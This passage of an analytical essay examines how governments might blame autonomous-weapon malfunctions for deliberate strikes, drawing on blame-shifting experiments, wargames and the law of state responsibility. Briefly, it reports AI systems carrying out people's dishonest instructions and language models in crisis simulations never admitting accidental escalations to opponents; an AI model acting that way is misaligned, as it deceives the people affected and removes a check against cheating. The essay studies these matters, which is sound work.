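*Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) reports the closest laboratory match to a rising malfunction rate. The experimenters recruited 120 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and put them in pairs, 59 of which completed the experiment. One player in each pair, the dictator, divided $20 between the two. Chance overrode the dictator's choice with a probability that everyone knew. Half of these overrides gave the other player almost nothing, and half gave that player almost everything. At the end, the experimenters publicly identified the players and the amounts they had received, but did not reveal whether the dictator or chance had decided.

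Each dictator made choices with the probability of an override at 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent. For 29 of the pairs, the unfair override left the other player with $1. With no chance of an override, 3 percent of these dictators gave $1 and 69 percent split the money equally. With a 75 percent chance of one, 48 percent gave $1 and 34 percent split it equally. These figures count only the dictators' own choices, not the overrides.

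The dictators also copied the result that chance could produce. In the other 30 pairs, the unfair override left the other player with nothing, and no dictator chose to give $1. A government that behaved the same way would make an attack it ordered look like its machines' usual faults. If its drones often drift over one stretch of border in bad weather, it would order the attack there during a storm.

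Andreoni and Bernheim explain this with a model in which a dictator who gives away a share x of the money gets a total benefit of:

F(1 − x, m) + tG(x − ½)

The first part, F, grows with the money the dictator keeps and with m, the dictator's reputation for fairness. In the second part, G is highest at an equal split, and t is how much the dictator cares about fairness. Observers can't see t, so they guess it from x. If chance often gives the other player $1, a dictator who chooses to give $1 loses less reputation, because observers know chance may have set the amount. The model therefore predicts that as overrides become more common, more dictators give $1 and fewer split equally.

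In estimates that combine both groups of pairs, raising the probability of an override from 0 to 25 percent made a typical dictator about 47 percentage points more likely to copy the unfair override. Going from 25 to 50 percent added about 35 points, and going from 50 to 75 percent made no clear difference. If malfunctions work the same way, making very unreliable machines somewhat more reliable might not reduce cheating much.

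But even the lowest rate of overrides, 25 percent, was high by the standards of real machines. At that rate, chance forced the unfair result in one game in eight. The experiment can't show whether an honest government's 2 percent yearly chance of an incident would tempt anyone to cheat. The players also knew the exact odds, which a victim of a drone strike has to guess. And nobody could investigate or punish the dictator.

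The experiment suggests a correction to the guilt formula, which held the share of violators fixed as the malfunction rate rose. If more malfunctions also tempt more governments to cheat, an incident is stronger evidence of guilt than the formula implied. Suppose that raising the malfunction rate from 2 to 10 percent doubles the share of violators from 20 to 40 percent. The chance of guilt after an incident is then 40 percent, rather than the 20 percent it would be if the share of violators hadn't changed. A victim that requires a 50 percent chance of guilt before punishing still wouldn't punish, but twice as many governments would be cheating.

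### Whom people punish

Delegating a decision can reduce a person's punishment even when everybody knows who delegated it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four: a leader, a deputy and two recipients. The leader could give everyone 5 points (worth 3 Swiss francs each), give the leader and deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each, or let the deputy choose between these two splits. One recipient could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

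In a separate version, the leader could delegate to a computerised die instead of the deputy. Everyone knew that the die had a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair split. The table shows how many points recipients took away on average after an unfair split, with 144 people in the deputy version and 132 in the die version:

| What the leader did | Points taken from the leader | Points taken from the deputy |
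|---|---|---|
| Chose the unfair split (deputy version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegated to the deputy, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Chose the unfair split (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Delegated to the die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the deputy reduced the leader's punishment by 69 percent, and delegating to the die reduced it by 36 percent. The larger reduction from delegating to a person may explain why a government that can blame either a sergeant or software would rather blame the sergeant, even though nobody can cross-examine software.

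Recipients also judged the gamble by its outcome. They took 0.56 points from the leader when the die produced the fair split and 2.98 when it produced the unfair one, even though the leader had made the same decision. Similarly, a commander who sends out drones with no time limit might escape criticism for months, until one hits a fuel depot.

Leaders used delegation to avoid punishment. The share who delegated to the deputy was 17 percent when recipients couldn't punish and 56 percent when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for leaders who chose the fair split themselves and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. Fewer leaders delegated to the die (39 percent), but with only 33 to 36 leaders in each version, that difference could be due to chance.

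In another version, 96 people played ten rounds. Leaders delegated 53 percent of the time in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five, but recipients did not become stricter with leaders who delegated. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so recipients could not build up a record of a particular leader's behaviour, the way a neighbour that has lost three ships to the same navy can. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the argument that an excuse wears out with repeated use.

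Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that helps to explain who gets the blame. It is based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair split. Given the participants' choices, an observer would have estimated that probability at about 39 percent before anyone acted. Delegating to the deputy raised it to 40 percent, and a deputy who chose the unfair split raised it to 100 percent. The leader therefore bears about 2 percent of the responsibility and the deputy 98 percent. A leader who delegates to a die bears all of it, because the measure assigns no responsibility to chance.

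The measure predicted punishment better than explanations based on unequal payoffs or intentions, but people did not follow it exactly. When a deputy chose the unfair split, the leader lost about a quarter of the points that recipients took from the two of them, not the 2 percent that the measure implied. When a die roll produced the unfair split, recipients punished leaders less than when leaders chose it personally, although leaders were fully responsible by this measure in both cases. If victims react to weapons in the same way, a commander who knowingly releases a dangerously unreliable drone will get less blame than one who orders the strike, even if everyone knows what he did.

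Attempts to shift blame can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients how much they would get. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokesperson delivered the message. A defence ministry that sends a spokesman to blame the software might therefore make people angrier, especially if he sounds evasive.

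### Telling a machine to cheat

Unlike a die, a software agent can follow instructions. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Köbis and colleagues examined what happens when people delegate to AI systems and can ask them to be dishonest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people do make such requests, and that the way they instruct the machine matters. Machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

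Software that complies with dishonest requests removes a safeguard that human subordinates provide. If a manager asks an accountant to invent expenses, the accountant may refuse or report the request. Software that complies does neither unless someone has designed it to. Developers can change how their models respond to dishonest requests, so later systems may not comply as often as those Köbis and colleagues tested.

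The type of instruction also affects what evidence an investigator can find afterwards. "Claim expenses I never had" shows intent, but "get me the largest refund you can" does not, even if the user expects the software to lie. The vague instruction is like a commander's choice of a wide search area. In both cases, the result is not a malfunction if the machine did what its user wanted.

### From students to governments

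The students who played the dictator in Dana and colleagues' experiment and in Andreoni and Bernheim's had an excuse that nobody could disprove. Governments can rarely be sure of that. Iran dropped its claim that Flight 752 had a mechanical fault after three days because foreign investigators could examine the wreckage. A government that expects its victim to recover a drone's memory should be less tempted than the students were. If the drone burns up and all the records are on the government's own servers, its position is closer to the students'.

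The motives may differ too. A student who keeps an extra dollar knows that it is selfish, and may want an excuse to feel less guilty. An officer who believes that a forbidden strike will protect his country may feel no guilt, but he would still value an excuse that prevented sanctions or retaliation. That makes Bartling and Fischbacher's results on punishment more relevant to him than the experiments in which nobody could punish. In their experiment, however, recipients could take at most 7 points, worth 21 francs, from a leader. Both the gains from cheating and the penalties are far larger for a government, and these experiments don't show how people would weigh them.

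Governments and companies also make decisions in groups. Regner had two players decide together, and the unfair division took effect only if both chose it. Nine of 20 players chose it, compared with 1 of 16 who decided alone without an excuse. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues point out that a setup like this offers no real deniability, because a stranger who gets the unfair amount can tell that everyone chose it. Each player may have felt less responsible, or expected the other to be fair. Five officials who all have to approve a drone's settings could also feel less responsible, or each expect another to object.

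Involving more people also makes it more likely that somebody objects. Suppose 30 percent of officials would break a rule if they could blame a malfunction, and each decides independently. If any one of five officials can secretly change the settings, the chance that at least one would is 83 percent. If all five have to agree, the chance that the settings are changed is about 0.2 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because people who work together influence each other, and a commander who wants the strike can choose colleagues who won't object.

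## False blame and the risk of escalation

A government that has kept every human-control rule can still come under attack because of something its machine did by mistake. The victim takes an honest malfunction for an ordered strike and hits back. The owner, which knows that it ordered nothing, sees the reply as the opening attack of a war and answers it. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

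1. An honest malfunction can look like a deliberate attack.
2. The victim can't establish the cause before it has to decide what to do.
3. The victim discounts an innocent owner's explanation, because a guilty owner would say the same thing.
4. The victim would rather strike back than wait.

Each premise is true of some incidents. If each held in half of all serious incidents, independently of the others, one incident in 16 would end in mistaken retaliation. But the premises probably aren't independent, because a victim that feels it must strike quickly has less time to investigate and less patience for explanations.

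### Malfunctions that look like attacks

Three hypothetical cases from international-law scholarship show how an innocent party could get the blame. In all three, a government keeps armed underwater vehicles at sea for its defence. In two, the vehicles fire missiles at the source of any attack or imminent attack that their software detects.

In the simplest case, two foreign warships sail peacefully through the government's coastal waters, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles have passed the navy's standard tests, but their software classifies the ships as an imminent threat and the vehicles sink both. The developers may have used too little training data or made the software too sensitive, and they may never find out which.

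The survivors would see no sign of a fault, because the missiles flew properly and hit two warships, as they would have in a deliberate attack. Only the target classification was wrong. Unlike a broken part, target-recognition software that makes a mistake will tend to select something that resembles what it was built to attack. Autonomy may therefore make malfunctions look more like attacks than older kinds of failure did. The resemblance is weaker when the weapon hits something no enemy would have reason to attack, such as the grain dryer at Przewodów.

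Language models playing the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises also mistook accidental escalations for deliberate ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), 18 of 21 games included at least one accidental escalation. After Claude escalated by accident in one game, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent's signals were unreliable, but attributed this to a "consistent escalation bias" and did not consider a mechanical failure. Despite prompting, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental.

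These were models, not real governments, and their silence made the mistake easier to make. A government that hears nothing about an accident has little reason to suspect one. Real owners usually say something, as India did two days after its BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan.

### Too little time to find out

How long a victim can investigate depends on what it fears will happen next. If the country that lost the two warships can move the rest of its fleet out of range, it can wait for divers to examine the wrecks. If its other ships are stuck in a narrow strait with more of the vehicles, it may have only hours to investigate.

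A clash may also destroy the evidence of what caused it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines an autonomous American aircraft that classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have shown what each one did. Each government accuses the other of starting it, and a war follows.

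Leys doubts that a recorder would help much even if it survived. Investigators may work out why a weapon fired, but by then the two countries may already be fighting. This is a good objection for a war that begins within minutes, but it is less convincing for a crisis that lasts several days, as the disputes over stray drones and missiles did, because even a partial answer might come in time to matter.

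The owner may also be short of time. In the case of the two warships, the owner's engineers don't know why the software failed, so on the first evening an honest spokesman can only say that the navy gave no order and is investigating. That will sound evasive. If he guesses at the cause and is wrong, he will have to change his story in the middle of the crisis.

### An explanation that a guilty party would also give

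If innocent and guilty owners would both blame a malfunction, hearing that explanation gives the victim no evidence of innocence or guilt. Suppose the victim thought there was a 30 percent chance of a deliberate attack before the owner blamed a malfunction. The victim should still put the chance at 30 percent afterward, and so should still think an accident is more likely, even if it distrusts the owner completely.

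Disbelieving a denial therefore leads to false blame only when the victim was already inclined to suspect an attack or treats the denial itself as suspicious. Rivals with a long history of lying to each other may well do both.

An innocent owner can make its denial more believable by doing something a guilty one would be reluctant to do. For example, it could order all its underwater vehicles back to port, which would leave a guilty owner without the means for its next attack. Suppose nine in ten innocent owners would do this within a day, but only three in ten guilty ones. A victim that was 50 percent sure of the owner's guilt would be only 25 percent sure after seeing the vehicles recalled within a day.

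But the owner needs those vehicles most at this moment. Its neighbour has just lost two warships and may be about to attack, and bringing the vehicles home would leave the coast undefended, so many innocent owners might refuse. If the victim understood this, it would not infer much from a refusal, but a frightened government might not consider how the crisis looks to the owner.

### Whether to strike back or wait

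The threshold from the patrol-boat example, C / (B + C), also applies to military retaliation. Here C is the harm from attacking an innocent country, and B is what the victim gains by quickly attacking a guilty one.

If a mistaken war would do ten times as much harm as quick retaliation could prevent, the victim should wait unless it is at least 91 percent sure the system's owner is to blame. But if waiting could lose the victim most of its navy, and a limited strike on an innocent owner would do a tenth as much harm, the threshold drops to 9 percent, and almost any malfunction would be enough to set off a strike. The same evidence can therefore justify either waiting or attacking, depending on how exposed the victim's forces are.

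Poland and Pakistan could wait after missiles and drones landed on their territory, because the damage was small and a second strike seemed unlikely to disarm either country.

Waiting doesn't guarantee the right answer, however. In February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 sailors. A naval court of inquiry investigated for over a month and blamed a mine, and in April the United States went to war with Spain. The court was probably wrong. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, though historians still argue about the cause. The United States also had other reasons to fight Spain, so the explosion doesn't fully explain the war.

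### A rival behind the malfunction

The hypothetical cruise ship case adds sabotage by a rival, who corrupts the data a government uses to train its underwater vehicles or changes the software after the navy has tested it. The vehicles then mistake a neighbouring country's cruise ship, which can carry 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in the neighbour's territory. The rival knows that the vehicles might attack harmless targets but does not necessarily intend them to.

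The neighbour's investigators could recover pieces of the missiles and correctly trace them to the government that owned the vehicles. If they concluded that this government had ordered the attack, they would be blaming the wrong party even though their evidence was accurate. The owner might not know about the sabotage. If it found out and said so, it would sound like a violator making excuses, especially if the rival had carefully hidden its part.

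Nuclear strategists in the 1950s and 1960s worried about a similar danger, which they called catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately starts a war between two others. Herman Kahn discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as one way a nuclear war could begin. A small nuclear power might, for instance, fire a missile at one superpower and hope that it blamed the other.

That plan needs a missile and a convincing disguise. A saboteur that corrupts another country's autonomous weapon needs neither, because the weapon already belongs to the country that will be blamed. But the saboteur has much less control. It can't easily choose when the weapon will fail or what it will hit, and the vehicles might sink one of the saboteur's own ships. If anyone traces the interference, the saboteur will have made enemies of both countries. It also can't ensure that the country that lost the cruise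 ship will want to retaliate, which the plan requires.

For these reasons, a plot to start a war seems less likely than a smaller operation that goes wrong. A government might tamper with its rival's weapons only to make them unreliable in a future war, but the weapons might then attack an uninvolved country. The government would have good reason to hide its role, even if admitting it could stop the fighting.

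### Machines that provoke each other

In the last of the three cases, one government's underwater vehicles meet another's just outside the first government's coastal waters. Both governments have tested their vehicles in what they thought were realistic conditions, but neither expected them to encounter another uncrewed system.

The first government's vehicles move closer and use active sonar to gather information about the others. The second government's vehicles jam the sonar with noise. The first government's software treats jamming as hostile, so it fires warning shots near the source. The second government's software is set to defend against anything that shoots in its direction, so it launches missiles and sinks every vehicle on the other side.

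Each government can now point to the same events and call the other the attacker. One lost its vehicles after firing only warning shots, and the other came under fire after only blocking a sonar. Both will truthfully say that nobody ordered an attack.

In this case, the programmers had already decided whether to strike back or wait when they wrote the response to incoming fire. The two governments can still choose patience afterwards, which should be easier because nobody died. It would be much harder if the missiles had gone on to hit a crewed ship following the vehicles.

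Leys compares such encounters to flash crashes on Wall Street, in which trading programs respond to each other's sales so fast that nobody understands what is happening until it is over. A stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the trades, but no equivalent authority can intervene between two hostile navies. New software on either side can also make lessons from the previous encounter obsolete.

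### Letting both sides call it an accident

The opposing view is that doubt about intent prevents wars. If nobody can prove that an attack was deliberate, both governments can call it an accident and stand down. The political scientist Austin Carson made a related argument in *Secret Wars* (2018), that rival powers often hide their part in a conflict, and help to hide each other's, to keep it limited. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly because public anger might have forced it into a wider war.

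An autonomous weapon could offer a similar way out even when everybody has seen the wreckage, because the intention behind the strike is still hidden. As in the tacit collusion that Cormac and Aldrich describe, neither government has to be fooled. While the cause is in doubt, the victim's leaders can say it would be irresponsible to go to war over what may have been a software error. If investigators proved that an officer had ordered the sinking of the two warships, those leaders would find it much harder to explain to voters why they were doing nothing.

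Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish military jet in Turkey's own airspace, with several prominent politicians on board. Russia says that the automatic targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey asks the United States for military action under the NATO treaty. Washington doesn't want to fight Russia, so it points to the possible accident, which would leave no one to blame and therefore no one to attack. It proposes international inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries instead.

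This example's weak point is that no Americans died. The possibility of an accident gives the United States a reason not to do what Turkey wants, but Turkey's government would still have to answer to the families of the dead. Leys accepts that leaders may hold the system's owner responsible whether or not the attack was an accident, and may retaliate to protect their credibility.

### What officers did when they lost a drone

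*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides some of the best evidence on restraint. Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which played the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had been killed. The scenario was otherwise the same.

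| What the team did | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Discussed destroying Katunia's ability to attack again | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one concluded that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Their plans still included a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drone flights and a threat to use force next time. The teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the fighting. One team debated whether to destroy a whole company of missile launchers or use no force yet, and settled on hitting a single launcher from friendly airspace.

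Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three teams with a crewed plane chose strikes and none of the four with a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes regardless, the chance that they would be exactly those three is one in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they too preferred milder responses after the loss of a drone. The difference held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain it.

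Real governments have behaved in similar ways. Lin-Greenberg points out that Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack, not an airstrike.

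These results support only part of the argument that countries will respond calmly. Every team knew who had fired and that the shot was deliberate, so the games did not test whether doubt about the cause makes people more patient. They showed that people are more restrained when the victim has lost only a machine. That helps explain why the underwater vehicles that sank each other might not start a war, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from a country whose warships sank with their crews.

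Restraint can also lead to more incidents. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they did not expect retaliation. Leys describes a similar effect in a South China Sea scenario, where a Chinese drone harasses an American fighter and one of the fighter's autonomous escorts rams the drone to protect the pilot. No one dies, each side accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that crises over such patrols may become more common but less dangerous.

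Whether the total risk falls depends on how many collisions occur and how likely each one is to start a battle. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two collisions in ten years, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a battle. The chance of at least one battle is about 10 percent. If uncrewed patrols lead to 20 collisions in the same period, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one battle rises to about 18 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that many minor incidents can be more dangerous than a few serious ones.

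### When a machine kills soldiers

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, tested something much closer to the malfunction excuse. In an experiment, they asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation if it involved an AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

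The experts judged the machine's owner more harshly even though the experiment described both sets of deaths as accidental, so a suspicion that the AI was a cover story does not explain their judgment. They may have thought that anyone who deploys a weapon that can make its own mistakes has accepted that risk, whereas no army can avoid having soldiers who make errors.

This means an innocent owner may suffer retaliation even after convincing everyone that its weapon malfunctioned. It also makes the excuse less useful to a violator, who would do better to blame a soldier's mistake. However, the experts did not compare the accident with a deliberate attack, so a violator might still prefer to be blamed for a deadly software error than for an intentional killing.

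The patrol-boat example shows how such a reaction could change the reward for cheating. When compliant governments have a 5 percent chance of an incident each year, the chance that the owner is guilty after a sinking is 0.33, so a victim with a threshold of 0.5 does not punish. But if the victim's officials think that even an honest owner deserves some punishment for using such boats, they will be less troubled by punishing one by mistake. If that mistake counts for only 40 percent as much as before, the threshold drops to 0.29 and the victim punishes.

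Under that harsher policy, a violator has a 10 percent chance of being punished each year, and a compliant government has a 5 percent chance. The policy therefore deters some cheating, but two thirds of the governments it punishes have kept the rule. People might accept that if the punishment is a fine, but if it is a missile strike, the policy will start the conflicts expected from the four premises.

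In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's other experiment, experts were less likely to support military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A victim might therefore hesitate if its own software concluded that a strike was deliberate, at least if its officials knew that the conclusion came from software. So distrust of AI could make officials slower to act on a warning from AI but quicker to retaliate after a rival's machine had killed their soldiers.

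All of these experts were Americans judging a rival. Estonia's patience with Ukrainian drones suggests that people more readily forgive accidents involving an ally's machines, although those drones killed no Estonians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a later survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The survey measured support for using autonomous weapons, not for retaliating after an accident. It is weak evidence that people outside the United States also worry about machines' mistakes, and it doesn't show that Chinese or Russian officials would respond to an accident as the American experts did.

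### When doubt calms a crisis and when it inflames one

Whether an incident escalates probably depends most on whether anyone dies. If two drones collide, both governments can dismiss the loss, and uncertainty about the cause gives them another reason to do so. But the wargames and the expert survey both suggest that people will want a response when a machine has killed soldiers, and calling the deaths an accident may not satisfy them.

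Doubt also needs time to have a calming effect. A government whose forces can survive a second attack loses little by waiting for an investigation, and public anger may cool before the investigation ends. If a second attack could destroy its missiles or trap its fleet, doubt is frightening because the first strike may have been the start of a larger attack. An automatic response leaves no time to wait, as happened with the underwater vehicles.

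Both governments must also want a way out and be able to take it. Leaders who control the press, or whose voters know little about the incident, can accept a doubtful explanation without much trouble. A leader whose opponents are already calling him weak will find that harder. An ally can make accepting the explanation easier or harder. In the example of the Turkish jet, the United States could press Turkey to accept inspections, but it might also have to promise Turkey more protection in return.

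People who accept malfunction as the explanation for one accident may be enraged to hear it again after the fourth. Even if all four were genuine malfunctions, the victim can reasonably ask why the owner kept sending out the same machines. At that point, the owner's evident willingness to let others bear the risk matters more than the suspicion of a deliberate attack.

The owner must also be able to stop its weapons. In Leys's scenario of an American war with China, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire, but a submersible that hasn't received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't recall the submersibles until they replace the satellites, and China breaks off the talks. Even if the Chinese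 negotiators believed this explanation, they would have good reason to leave, because the submersibles would still be just as dangerous to their ships.

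## Who must answer when the cause cannot be proved

The families of the four workers killed at the fuel depot will want compensation whether or not anyone finds out why the drone struck. Their government has to decide what it can claim from a neighbouring state that admits the drone was its own but says the software failed. Under international law, the neighbour will struggle to deny that the strike was its act. It can more easily argue that the strike broke no rule, or that it had taken enough care.

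### A malfunction is still the state's act

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Most lawyers accept that the articles largely reflect customary law, which binds all states, though they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an action or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

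Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when an organ acting in its official capacity "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for the acts of Mexican officers who had demanded money from a Frenchman named Caire and killed him when he didn't pay. Mexico would have avoided responsibility only if the officers' act had been purely private. So a government that blames the depot strike on a disobedient officer still has to answer for it.

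In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) traces the state's responsibility through the person who released the drone, since the drone itself is neither a state organ nor a person. The laws of war impose duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, including the commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. His decision is the state's conduct, even if he never expected the weapon to select the depot.

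Pacholska finds it unfair that, even when a thoroughly tested weapon fails in conditions like those of its tests, the state's responsibility still depends on finding that its commander did wrong, and that he may face a disciplinary or criminal charge. She suggests that lawyers could treat a weapon able to rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for what it does. No such weapon exists, and no state has tried the idea. International law has no general rule on responsibility for a state's objects, only special rules for a few, such as spacecraft.

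The case for attributing the harm to the state is weakest when an outsider has taken control of its drone. The state can then attribute the drone's actions to the outsider. But if the state had left the control link unprotected, that omission was the state's own conduct, and the dispute is about how much security it should have provided.

### When a mistake breaks a rule

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that the general rules of state responsibility do not require fault. The obligation in question determines whether a state is responsible only if it was careless or meant to do harm.

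The drafters of a human-control rule can largely decide in advance whether the cause of a failure matters. If a treaty prohibits weapons from firing without a person's approval, a state whose drone does so has broken the treaty, whatever the cause. If the treaty only requires states to take reasonable steps to ensure approval, somebody has to examine whether the steps were reasonable. The September 2026 text, in which states are asked to provide for stopping a weapon as far as feasible, is closer to the second kind, so it leaves more room for a state to blame a malfunction.

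Existing law also applies to the depot. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter excuses an honest mistake. It allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could mean that the attack must be real. But after an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had acted on a mistake of fact. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

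The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively concludes that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state that had to defend itself immediately. That could help the owner of the underwater vehicles that mistook two passing warships for attackers. It would not help the owner of a drone that drifted over a border and hit a depot, because the drone was not responding to an apparent attack.

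A similar dispute arises under the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets. Pacholska tests this requirement with an invented case. An automated gun guards a military base. At night, villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group and walk towards the base, ignoring warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska finds it defensible to say that he broke no rule, assuming he could have done nothing more to check. In the other, the gun fires without separate confirmation. She considers that a breach because the commander had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

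Pacholska bases this partly on a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but said the damage alone did not prove a violation. It looked for unlawful conduct, such as deliberate targeting or indiscriminate attack. Pacholska concludes that the gap in responsibility comes from the laws of war and predates AI. A commander's reasonable mistake has the same legal effect whether a sentry or a computer misinformed him.

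Her conclusion about the law is persuasive, but software can make the facts harder to establish. A court can ask a sentry what he saw. To learn why image-recognition software classified a villager as a fighter, the court may need the software, the sensor data and the training records, and even the developers may be unable to explain the error.

Governments disagree too. Bo and colleagues report that the United States told the UN experts in 2021 that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). Switzerland had said in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including when a weapon malfunctions. The American position makes malfunction a much more useful excuse, because a government that persuades a court that its weapon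 failed is much closer to showing that it broke no rule.

Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list a weapon's possible failures during development and classify each one as an accident or an error for which somebody may be responsible. A government would then find it harder to choose a convenient category after a failure. But the most troublesome failures are likely to be ones nobody thought to list.

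### Why force majeure rarely fits

A state can also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach it could not avoid. Under Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made it materially impossible, not just difficult, for the state to meet its obligation.

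Even then, the plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors. It also fails if the state had assumed the risk.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) contrasts two kinds of military accident. In 1906, French officers at firing practice aboard a warship killed an American on a passing ship. Nobody had meant to hit him, but France had to pay because its officers had been negligent. But if an aircraft gets into distress through no fault of its crew and accidentally releases its bombs, that could be force majeure.

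Albader then applies the conditions to autonomous weapons and rejects the plea on almost every one. She argues that a state can't call a malfunction unforeseen, because such weapons have malfunctioned before. In 2007, a semi-autonomous South African weapon killed and wounded several of the country's own soldiers. She also argues that the malfunction is not beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon.

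A state has a better argument when its weapon was hijacked. No system is completely secure, and once an intruder has control, the state may have no way to stop an attack. Albader accepts that this could satisfy the test of material impossibility but says the plea must still fail, because a state that deploys an autonomous weapon assumes the risk that it will malfunction or be hacked. She compares this with the 1972 space liability convention, under which a launching state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground.

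The argument about assumed risk is too broad. Every air force knows that its aircraft may get into distress, so if using a risky machine were enough to assume the risk, the accidental release of the bombs could never count as force majeure either. Under the test Albader quotes, a state assumes a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication. States expressly assumed the risk when they joined the space convention, but they have made no such agreement about autonomous weapons. Her warning that states could otherwise always escape responsibility is a good reason to write a new rule, but it doesn't show that one already exists.

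Pacholska reads current practice more leniently. She writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a failure in design. If that is right, a seized fin might excuse a stray drone, but software that had learned to mistake tanker lorries for missile launchers would not. The two scholars therefore differ mainly over broken parts, and neither would excuse most AI mistakes. A violator that understood this would blame a broken part, though a broken part rarely explains a precise hit on a depot.

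What counts as unforeseen also changes over time. In 2015, a state might have had a good case for force majeure if its underwater vehicles had met another country's and started a fight. Now that many navies are building such vehicles, a state should expect such encounters and test its vehicles for them.

A successful plea excuses the state only while compliance is impossible, so a government that regains its radio link after ten minutes must then recall the drone. Under Article 27, the excuse also does not settle whether the state must compensate the victim for the loss.

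### How careful the owner must be

If the owner cannot rely on force majeure, the outcome may depend on the standard of care, meaning how hard the state must have tried to avoid the mistake. States seem most likely to accept a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness. The owner must have honestly believed that its weapon would operate lawfully, and a sensible government with the same information could have believed this too, so honest belief is not enough if the navy skipped its tests.

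A stricter proposed standard is an "abundance of caution". Before deployment, the owner would have to show that the system is very reliable, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and run it against other autonomous systems. Some lawyers would say a reasonable government should do these things anyway, which would make the two standards the same. Others think governments wouldn't yet accept a legal duty this demanding.

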